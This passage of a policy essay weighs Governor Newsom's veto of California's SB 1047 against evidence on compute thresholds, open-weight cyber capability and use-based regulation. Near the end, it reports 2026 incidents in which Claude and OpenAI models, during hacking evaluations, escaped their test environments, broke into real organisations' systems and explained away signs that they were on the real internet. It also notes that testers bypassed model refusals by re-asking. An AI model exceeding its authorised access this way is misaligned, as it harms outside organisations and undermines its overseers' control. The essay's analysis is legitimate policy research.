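The evidence for the other motives is mixed. The Los Angeles Times found that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall. It also found that Salesforce's chief executive, who interviewed Newsom on stage that September, was godfather to Newsom's eldest child. But Newsom had signed a law that year on addictive social media feeds over the industry's objections. His own account suggests that his views on coverage tests were not settled. He told the newspaper that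 SB 1047 was the kind of bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was". Backstage at the conference, he had listened to two leading figures in AI argue for and against signing it.

Newsom was also fairly open about his worry for the industry. He had talked about it publicly on 17 September, when the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 per cent. His veto message opens by noting that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and closes with a warning against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". The suspicion is that he gave more prominence to a more popular reason. He had some incentive to do so, because a governor rejecting a popular safety bill would prefer people to think it was too weak. A poll with wording that Ball had helped to write found 62 per cent support for the bill and 25 per cent opposition.

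Ball left open why Newsom had vetoed the bill. He thought people on social media were wrong to conclude that the governor had given up on regulating AI, citing the seventeen new laws and the passage about a California-only approach. Mowshowitz agreed that Newsom wanted to regulate, but he expected the result to be worse than SB 1047, with obligations for the small companies and academics that the bill had exempted. When Jack Clark of Anthropic publicly welcomed Newsom's support for safety policies, Mowshowitz took the statement to be diplomacy.

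Ball and Mowshowitz were right that Newsom meant to regulate, since he signed SB 53 a year later. But SB 53 regulates frontier developers and, like SB 1047, uses training compute to identify them. His complaint that SB 1047 ignored deployment was therefore probably never a firm principle.

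## Does training compute pick out the dangerous models?

Newsom warned that smaller models might become as dangerous as the largest ones, and that prediction can now be checked against two years of evidence. A compute threshold can fail by missing a dangerous small model, as he warned, or by burdening a harmless large one, as he also complained. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports that the Chamber of Progress, a trade association that opposed SB 1047, has since warned that using compute costs to flag risky models could lead to both errors.

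### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the best measure then available for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should look at. They relied on three correlations. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting their data, and the relationship is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. Models with smaller errors tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage, because people can misuse them for harder tasks and rely on them more widely.

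None of these correlations is tight. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and other abilities seemed to appear suddenly. The risk from a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They preferred compute anyway because better measures come later and cost more. A lab knows its compute figure before training, so it can, for example, tighten security before there is a model to steal. A cloud provider can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. A developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model, whereas it might be able to lower a benchmark score on purpose and lose very little capability.

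Models that use more compute also cost more to train. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of 10^25 at about $7 million, so a high threshold leaves out start-ups and universities. They also cited an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so the threshold will protect these smaller developers less over time unless the law also has a cost condition, as SB 1047 did.

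*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an early article on the AI policy news site Transformer, defended the thresholds on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It acknowledged that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

### The objections of 2024

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) replied that the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also thought policymakers overestimated how well anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models. Cohere drew on her essay in a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, which suggested thresholds that change over time and additional criteria for choosing models.

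Heim and Koessler thought Hooker's essay lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds. They agreed that compute was a bad basis for deciding which safety measures a model needs, and defended it only as a way to choose models for closer examination. The dispute was therefore partly about how much of a law should depend on a model's training compute.

Both papers recognised that a fixed threshold might go out of date. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, and Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that thresholds would give them another reason to do so. Start-ups, universities and most Chinese labs already had to economise because they could not get enough chips. Heim and Koessler regarded such improvements as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is a fair defence of the developers, but the resulting model still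 falls below the threshold.

A developer can also use distillation, training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model gains some of the existing model's ability, but its compute total does not include the compute used to train the existing model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a training run between several places as possible ways around a threshold. It also found that regulators still relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them. Cloud providers could help check the figures, as Heim and Koessler hoped, but a lab that trains on its own chips has no outside provider.

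### How many models are above 10^26

In July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above SB 1047's threshold. The first that the research institute Epoch AI identified was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. That May, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about ten notable models above 10^26 operations by 2026, around thirty by the start of 2027 and over two hundred by the start of 2030. The 2027 forecast ranged from about ten in a conservative scenario to eighty in an aggressive one. The paper counted only new training runs, so a model and its fine-tuned versions counted as one.

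The number that outsiders can identify is much smaller. In a mid-2025 review, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably used at least 10^25 operations. It put only two above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and marked the estimate for Claude as speculative. Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI's online summary still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026, although it also said that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year.

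The real total for 2026 is probably higher, but leading labs rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the most capable systems were the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withheld the number of parameters and the size of the training data. It also found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch's main forecast assumed growth of 18 per cent a year, so thirty by January 2027 may be too many.

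This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the most dangerous models of 2026 are the ones trained with the most compute. It would not have stopped SB 1047 from working, since developers would have had to calculate their own models' compute.

### Cheaper models with similar scores

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing those scores with its estimates of training compute shows that the two no longer correspond closely.

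| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

The last four models' scores are too close to rank, given their margins of error. But Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute. It also scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the compute. For comparison, eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later.

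At the $2 chip price in the earlier examples, Kimi K2.5's compute would have cost about $8 million. The model would have been far below SB 1047's threshold, and it is below the EU's too.

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, is a more awkward case for the bill. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, it was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. At the same price, that compute would have cost about $92 million, so the model would have fallen below the dollar threshold as well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explained that the big labs had put a lot of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long run. Some people suspected that Grok 4 lacked those improvements. A threshold on the run that produces a model would presumably not count experiments on other models, even though they are part of the reason the model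 is good.

This evidence shows that 10^26 operations cannot mark the same level of capability for long. It is consistent with scaling laws, which describe what happens when a developer adds compute and keeps its methods the same. The leading closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, also improved. GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These models may well have taken more compute to train than their predecessors, but Epoch's capability table lists no compute figure for GPT-5.5.

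### How far behind they are at hacking

A high score on general tests does not make a model dangerous. Among the harms that SB 1047 listed, government testers have published the most directly comparable results on cyberattacks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

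AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. It also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Epoch AI have made their own comparisons.

| Open-weight model | Test | Months behind closed models |
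|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, separate cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, separate cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, general capability | About 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber index | 6 to 7 |

AISI thought the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure is a reason to be cautious about that trend. CAISI's estimate covers more than hacking, which may explain why it is larger than AISI's for the same model.

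A few months can still make a large difference in ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models. TechInformed reported that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies nevertheless concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access and told it to. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not extend to well-protected companies.

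Open-weight models can be large, and these comparisons do not include training compute. Judging by their predecessors, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were probably below SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that training GLM-4.7, released six months before GLM-5.2, took 4.4 × 10^24 operations. To pass the threshold, GLM-5.2 would have needed 23 times as much compute as GLM-4.7, and Kimi K3 would have needed 17 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Training compute at the leading labs usually grows far more slowly than that.

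Some of the progress may have come from copying. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and wrote that Kimi K3's cyber results gave the accusation some support. If the accusation is true, Anthropic's compute helped produce a rival model whose compute total does not include it.

These models are also hard to control. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

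Newsom's warning has held up fairly well for hacking, although the newest and strongest abilities still appear first in closed models from the richest labs. Cheaper models reach a similar level some months later, and the original lab's safeguards then no longer restrict access to those abilities. AISI described the interval as time for defenders to prepare.

### Computation after training

Developers and users can also make a model more capable by using more compute each time they run it, for example by having it write out a longer chain of reasoning or try a problem many times. SB 1047's threshold did not count this compute, called inference compute.

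In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that enhancements made after the main training run could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They expected these gains to stay too small for a model to overtake one trained with several orders of magnitude more compute. The result for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 looks like a counterexample, though better training methods and data may explain much of it.

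*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) was more pessimistic, arguing that a model below the threshold might, with enough compute at run time, become as powerful as models above it, which "threatens to break this entire approach". But it also noted that extra compute eventually stops helping until researchers find better ways to use it, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. In AISI's network test, for example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, although it could have kept using tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

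No public figure cleanly separates the capability a model gains in its main training run from what it gains afterwards. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, offers a rough indication. Epoch thought o3 was probably built on a model at least as good as GPT-4o. On Epoch's index, o3 scores 147 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129. This 18-point difference is more than twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though part of it could come from a stronger starting model rather than from further training.

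When a lab does not disclose a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from benchmark scores. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch did not use this method for reasoning models such as o1, because the extra computation they use at run time may have changed the relationship between training compute and scores.

A legislature could try to add run-time compute to the threshold, but run-time compute depends on how each customer uses the model. The developer could not calculate it before training, and a model might cross the threshold for one customer and not for another. Such a rule would be partly use-based. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing thresholds ignored run-time compute. It concluded that they were still useful for picking out powerful models at the training stage, but not for governing what happens afterwards.

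### Small models for biology

Newsom wrote of "smaller, specialized models", but most of the evidence so far concerns smaller general-purpose models. Whether a model is specialized matters most in biology.

Heim and Koessler distinguished two kinds of biological model. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do one task. Language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, have more uses. The narrow tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of a general-purpose model, and data quality matters much more to their performance. Researchers had not established scaling laws for the narrow tools. Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold might make sense for the language models but were unsure about the narrow tools, partly because so many organisations could afford to train one.

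In 2024, one known model had been estimated to exceed the 10^23-operation threshold for biology in Biden's executive order. A year later, Epoch AI searched for biological models trained at 10^25 operations and found none. SB 1047 would therefore not have covered any biological model Epoch knew of.

That is a gap in coverage, but it does not show that any of these models is dangerous. The argument about biological tools rests on what they are designed to do and how little they cost to train, which is weaker evidence than AISI's count of the attack steps a language model completed. Newsom's claim that specialised models "may emerge" as equally dangerous was cautious enough to be reasonable, but the hacking tests do not confirm it.

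The boundary between specialised and general models has also become less clear since 2024. Epoch AI found that 17 per cent of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model, almost as many as acknowledged specialised AI tools. If biologists increasingly use general-purpose models, a threshold for those models covers more of biology than its critics assumed.

### A lower threshold, a capability test or neither

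Lowering the threshold would be a poor answer to the complaint that SB 1047 missed small models. A threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered the 33 models that Epoch found in mid-2025 but still missed Kimi K2.5. A threshold of 10^23 would have been low enough to cover some biological models, but Epoch counted at least 324 models above that level in May 2025 and considered only 156 of them notable. Most of the rest were unlikely to threaten anyone, and many of their developers would have been small firms that the bill was meant to spare.

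A capability test, such as the one SB 1047 had until June 2024, fits Newsom's objection better. The EU has a similar provision. Heim and Koessler explain that the European Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its data quality and number of users. The Commission could in principle classify a model like Kimi K2.5 this way.

The drawback of using a capability test to decide whether the law applies is that the developer must train the model first. The test therefore cannot replace compute for duties that begin before training, such as protecting the weights. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found researchers divided between keeping compute thresholds, avoiding them, and combining them with measures closer to actual risk. It suggested that thresholds based on both compute and test results might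 improve on either alone.

Newsom's objection is a weak argument for having no threshold at all. Every threshold draws a sharp line through risks that vary continuously, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observed, and a law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggested that even without a new statute, courts and regulators applying existing law might treat compute as a sign of how risky a system is.

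Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply to critics that compute is only a filter, used to select models for a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) took this position, arguing that compute should not directly determine whether a risk is acceptable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) added that if a law only requires developers to register their models, covering a model by mistake mostly just creates some paperwork. It accepted that rules blocking a model's release need a more careful weighing of costs and benefits.

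SB 1047 mostly used compute in this way, but a developer that found nothing dangerous in its tests still had to pay for audits and submit annual statements. Heim and Koessler wanted developers to be able to drop precautions that proved unnecessary, as the EU Act allows. Legislators could have resolved much of the complaint about harmless large models by restoring some version of the exemption they removed in June.

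The reply does not help with dangerous small models, because nobody looks more closely at a model the filter doesn't select. Tests of the largest models could have given California some months' warning of what cheaper ones would soon be able to do, but the bill's $100 million cost threshold would still have excluded the cheaper ones.

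## Can rules on use prevent catastrophic harm?

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 ignored how people deploy AI, an objection that a better threshold would not have addressed. He explained little in his veto message about why deployment should decide which systems a law covers, but critics of model-based regulation had been making that case since the spring.

### An ordinary email with a harmful attachment

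The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Ng credited with the idea, set it out in 2024 in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example was a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. The harm is in the file, which the model writing the email is not given. A model that refused to write such emails would also have to refuse the same request from an honest project manager.

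Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Someone planning an attack with a pathogen would mostly ask ordinary questions about synthetic biology. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Because the model lacks the facts that separate good uses from bad ones, training it to be more cautious makes it refuse innocent people while still helping some attackers. They concluded that the main defences should be where attacks arrive, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses for phishing.

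They allowed a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also wanted outside testers to keep using AI to attack systems, so that defenders would learn early what attackers could soon do.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee applied the argument to the veto a day later in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He replaced Ng's electric motor with the computer chip, imagining a legislator in 1984 who feared that chips would one day detonate bombs or run hidden cameras and so made manufacturers certify every new chip as safe. Lee wanted lawmakers to ask instead whether a finished product can act in the physical world, who its customers are, and whether a human checks its decisions. He added that nobody ships a bare model to consumers. That is broadly true, but a lab that publishes its model's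 weights gives a bare model to anyone with the hardware to run it.

Business groups focused more on who should be liable. In April 2024 CalChamber argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because no developer could foresee and block every harmful use. CalChamber's *Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper from February 2025, made a similar comparison with car engines. It also gave the hypothetical example of an outsider fine-tuning a model on chemical or biological weapons data that the original developer had never used.

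CalChamber overstated what SB 1047 demanded. It described developers as having to guarantee that nobody would misuse their models, but the final text required reasonable care and counted only harms that a model had caused or materially enabled. Still, the principle of holding the user responsible is sound for most misuse. If a man writes threatening letters with a chatbot, the police can find him and a court can punish him without asking how the lab trained its model.

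### Once the model is out

Mowshowitz thought this reasoning failed for catastrophes. Anyone with access to a general-purpose model can change its use by typing a different request, so a law that forbids some uses depends on users' cooperation, which terrorists and hostile governments will not give. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back or see what anyone does with them. Mowshowitz concluded that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model, and that only the developer can prevent one without massive intrusion into everyone else's affairs.

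Punishment also works less well as the harm grows. The threat of prison may not deter someone who is willing to die in an attack, and a small group of hackers could never pay for $500 million of damage.

Some users ignore the rules. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic could intervene after release because it still controlled the model these people were using. Nobody can intervene in this way when an attacker runs downloaded weights on his own machines.

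Narayanan and Kapoor had expected this kind of monitoring to work better than training models to refuse. Several hundred requests from one account reveal much more about the user's intentions than any single request. They therefore wanted anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for detecting and reporting misuse. The host may not be the lab that trained the model, so such a rule would fit neither SB 1047 nor CalChamber's plan to pursue only the bad actor.

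Lee and Mowshowitz largely agreed about open weights. Lee accepted that anyone could strip the safeguards from a published model, and thought SB 1047 therefore came close to banning large open-weight models. He objected to the bill on this ground, whereas Mowshowitz saw the loss of control as a reason not to release such models. Their disagreement is about how dangerous models are likely to become. A reader of Lee's article commented that regulating finished systems would be enough if AI were only ever as dangerous as computer chips, but that if it became as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments would want to control its components as they control fissile material.

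Others besides developers can help prevent catastrophic harm, so Mowshowitz was too quick to say that only developers can. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials, grow a pathogen without becoming infected, and spread it. Suppliers and laboratories can obstruct these steps even if the bioterrorist can get every answer from a model. Companies can also fix the flaws that an AI-assisted hacker would exploit. These defences are expensive, as Narayanan and Kapoor conceded, and people who gain nothing from the model bear much of the cost. The defences will still be needed once cheap models catch up with today's best ones, because by then no rule on the leading labs will keep those abilities out of reach.

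In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its deployment, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

### The complaint about basic functions

SB 1047 did not restrict any functions, as Mowshowitz also pointed out, so Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" does not fit the bill's text. The enrolled bill required the developer to judge the risk of the model as a whole rather than assess translation, scheduling and customer service one by one.

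Rules on use can produce far more paperwork than rules on models. Suppose 200 large employers in Colorado rank job applicants with tools built on the same model. Colorado's 2024 law would have required at least 200 impact assessments a year, one from each employer. SB 1047 would have required the model's developer to assess the model before releasing it and to review its precautions annually, however many customers it had.

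Mowshowitz exaggerated, however, when he wrote that a developer was "in the clear" once it had released a safe model. The bill required audits, annual statements and incident reports for as long as the model was in use. Newsom's complaint also had some merit if a model failed the test. A developer that could not reduce an unreasonable risk had to withhold the model from all commercial use, even by a delivery company that only wanted it to answer questions about lost parcels. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing an earlier version of the bill, expected such bans only in extreme cases.

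SB 1047 allowed developers to consider how a model would be deployed. Their testing procedures had to take safeguards into account where appropriate, and what counts as reasonable care depends on the circumstances. A lab could have decided to offer a model through its own servers, with filters and monitoring, but not to publish the weights. Newsom was right that the bill applied regardless of the setting in which a system was deployed, but the setting did affect what a careful developer would have had to do.

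### Harm during testing

Several AI models caused harm in 2026 while their developers were still testing them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, according to MLex (2026).

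By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. As a result, the models broke into real systems in seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. As is normal for such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

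These events can be read as support for Narayanan and Kapoor. The same actions would have hurt nobody in a sealed exercise, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models.

Anthropic changed its mind after a fuller investigation found that the models had seen considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and had tended to explain it away. The company then recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In one recreated exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent.

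Since the exercise was the same, the difference must come largely from the models. So at least part of what people mean by safety is a property of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to other failures, so the result does not refute them. But it does expose an assumption in the phishing example, that the model lacks context because a person withholds the harmful part. A model that explores a network for a day gathers much of the context on its own, and it can respond to that context well or badly. When researchers gave one of the models clues that nobody had authorised its attack, it went ahead much less often.

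The company reported these findings itself, and was unsure how far results from a simulation carry over to the real world. It has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its staff and the transcripts for an independent investigation.

The incidents count against leaving catastrophic risk to laws against bad actors, because no user intended harm. The testers had asked for an attack on a fictional target. A court might find someone negligent, but only after the break-in. Careful isolation would not remove the problem either, since some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*,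 published by Reuters, reports the institute's finding that some agents had directed potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations.

Colorado's 2024 law would not have applied to any of this, because it covers decisions such as who gets a job or a loan, not computer break-ins. SB 1047 would have applied to the lab if the model passed the thresholds, but it may not have achieved much. It would have let the lab test the model before finishing its safety assessment. The lab's duty of care would have begun before training and could have included securing the test environments. But the lab would have had to report an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests damage close to $500 million, so the lab could have argued that it had nothing to report.

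The 72-hour deadline for reports would also have started only when the lab learned of the incident. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Mowshowitz is right that the developer is the one who can act beforehand, but the developer may not know there is a problem.

### Whether the EU Act covers a model under test

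*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the incidents had prompted the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models and systems not yet placed on the market or put into service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not seem to settle what happens when a test that was meant to be sealed accidentally reaches the real world.

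The European Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green politician who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies legal certainty. He thought the Act would need updating if the exemption did cover a model that had escaped its test environment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejected the view that the exemption covered such a model and argued that the Act could not leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent operating in the real world.

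Before the incidents, Pistillo (2025) had argued in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the law could cover a company that makes an AI system available to its own staff, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Research and testing before that point were arguably exempt. On this view, an AI company may already have duties under the Act if its European office uses a new system to help with recruitment, but may have none for an unreleased model that its security team is testing in California.

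Pistillo also pointed out that when the Act does cover a general-purpose model, its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. The Commission could therefore argue that these duties applied before release to models a lab later sold in Europe. That argument is weaker for a model that never becomes a product, and one of the four models in Anthropic's assessment was an internal research model.

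The Commission has sent information requests to more than thirty AI companies. Lawyers still dispute how far the Act reaches, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

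A law based on models does not necessarily cover testing, as the EU's duties for general-purpose models show. Coverage also depends on when the duties begin. The EU ties its rules to the market, so it is open to dispute whether they cover anything earlier. SB 1047 placed its first duties before training, and Pistillo notes that California's later law, SB 53, expressly covers internal use.

### How much of the economy is "high stakes"

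Rules on use also impose burdens, and Dean Ball feared on Hyperdimensional that these could be heavier than SB 1047's. His main worry was about definitions. Lawmakers usually promise to regulate only high-stakes uses, but he argued that in American policy "high stakes" often comes to mean practically everything valuable. His example was "critical infrastructure", which sounds narrow but includes financial services, casinos and ballparks as well as highways and power plants.

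Ball also thought use-based rules would make governments obsessed with documenting AI. He asked readers to imagine filing paperwork for every new use of a computer to show that it had no adverse effect on decisions about housing, jobs or credit, even if the use had nothing to do with such decisions.

Lee accepted that rules for finished systems could easily be stricter than SB 1047. Mowshowitz expected an ever-growing list of things that deployers must make their AI do or not do, and feared that many would be absolute, with no allowance for reasonable care.

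Colorado's 2024 law supports part of this. It covered employment decisions, which every business with staff makes, so almost any company could have become a deployer. But it covered few of the tasks for which a company might use AI. A haulage firm that planned its routes with AI had no duties for that system, and acquired duties only if it used AI to help choose its drivers. It did not have to prove that the route planner had no effect on anyone's access to housing. The law's main duty was also to use reasonable care, the standard Mowshowitz thought such laws would abandon.

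Ball's warning is more convincing about future laws than about SB 24-205. Legislators can add to the eight areas of life the law covers without checking whether the paperwork it already requires has helped anyone. The burden also falls on thousands of businesses that know little about AI, and Colorado employers complained about it before the duties took effect.

### Why discrimination depends on the deployer

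Rules on use may still be worth their drawbacks where the deployer's choices cause the harm. Lee said lawmakers could sensibly ask, for example, whether a finished hiring system discriminates.

Suppose three employers buy the same résumé tool, which marks applicants down for any career gap of more than a year. Each employer receives applications from 100 women and 100 men.

| Employer | Applicants with a gap | How the employer uses the score | Applicants who get an interview |
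|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering firm hiring experienced staff | 30 women, 10 men | Rejects everyone with a gap | 70 women, 90 men |
| Bank hiring new graduates | 4 women, 4 men | Rejects everyone with a gap | 96 women, 96 men |
| Hospital hiring experienced staff | 30 women, 10 men | Interviews everyone, lowest scores last | 100 women, 100 men |

The model and its scoring are identical in all three cases, but only the engineering firm interviews fewer women than men. The bank avoids the disparity because of who applies, and the hospital because of how it uses the score. Whether the engineering firm has broken the law may also depend on whether the job really needs recent experience. The lab that trained the underlying model doesn't know these facts and couldn't learn them by testing the model for longer.

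A developer can still find some kinds of bias in advance, for example by submitting the same résumé under a man's name and a woman's name and comparing the scores. This may be why Narayanan and Kapoor thought their argument was weaker for bias than for misuse. It makes sense for the vendor to run such tests and pass on the results, and for the employer to check the outcomes for its own applicants. Colorado's 2024 law divided the work roughly this way.

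Rules on use are also easier to enforce against employers. Unlike a person who wants to release a pathogen, an employer has an address, usually wants to obey the law, and makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so regulators can look for patterns. It can also remedy a wrongful rejection by reconsidering the applicant or paying her compensation.

### Which harms each design can reach

Use-based rules suit cases where an identifiable organisation's decisions cause the harm and a court or an appeal can at least partly repair it. Model-based rules suit harms that would be too large to repair, where the person who causes them will not obey a rule but the developer can still reduce the risk.

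| Harm | Who can act before it happens | What the two designs can do |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool screens out more women than men | The employer, with help from the vendor | A use-based rule can reach it |
| A leading lab's model helps someone attack a power grid | The lab, before release, and the grid's operator | A model-based rule can reach the lab |
| A model breaks into outside systems during a test | The lab and whoever runs the test | A model-based rule can reach it if its duties begin before release |
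| A criminal writes scam emails with a hosted chatbot | The host, by watching for suspicious accounts, and email providers | Neither bill would have reached it |
| An attacker uses a cheap open-weight model to build a weapon | Its developer, before publishing the weights, and suppliers of materials | A compute threshold misses the developer, and the attacker will ignore a rule on use |

Newsom's objection is therefore right about the harms Colorado's law targeted and mostly wrong about those in SB 1047. A rule that applied only when someone deployed a model in a high-risk setting would have come too late for a model that escaped during testing, and it would have relied on the people most likely to cause a disaster to obey it. Rules on use can still help with catastrophic risk when they bind someone other than the attacker. For example, a state could require a power grid operator to test any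 AI system before letting it control the supply, and the operator would have good reason to comply.

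## What California and other states enacted for frontier developers

Newsom signed SB 53, California's next law on powerful AI, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It covers developers according to how much compute they use for training, and puts most of its duties on those with high revenue. Coverage does not depend on where or how people use the AI, which suggests that Newsom's earlier objection about deployment was not a firm principle. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same coverage test.

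### The experts' four kinds of threshold

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts for advice: Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June.

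Newsom had asked for help with the "deployment, use, and governance" of generative AI, which could have included how employers and landlords use it. The group understood his request to be about frontier models, so it concentrated on those. It took no position on any particular bill.

One chapter deals with how a law should decide which developers to cover. It compares four kinds of threshold.

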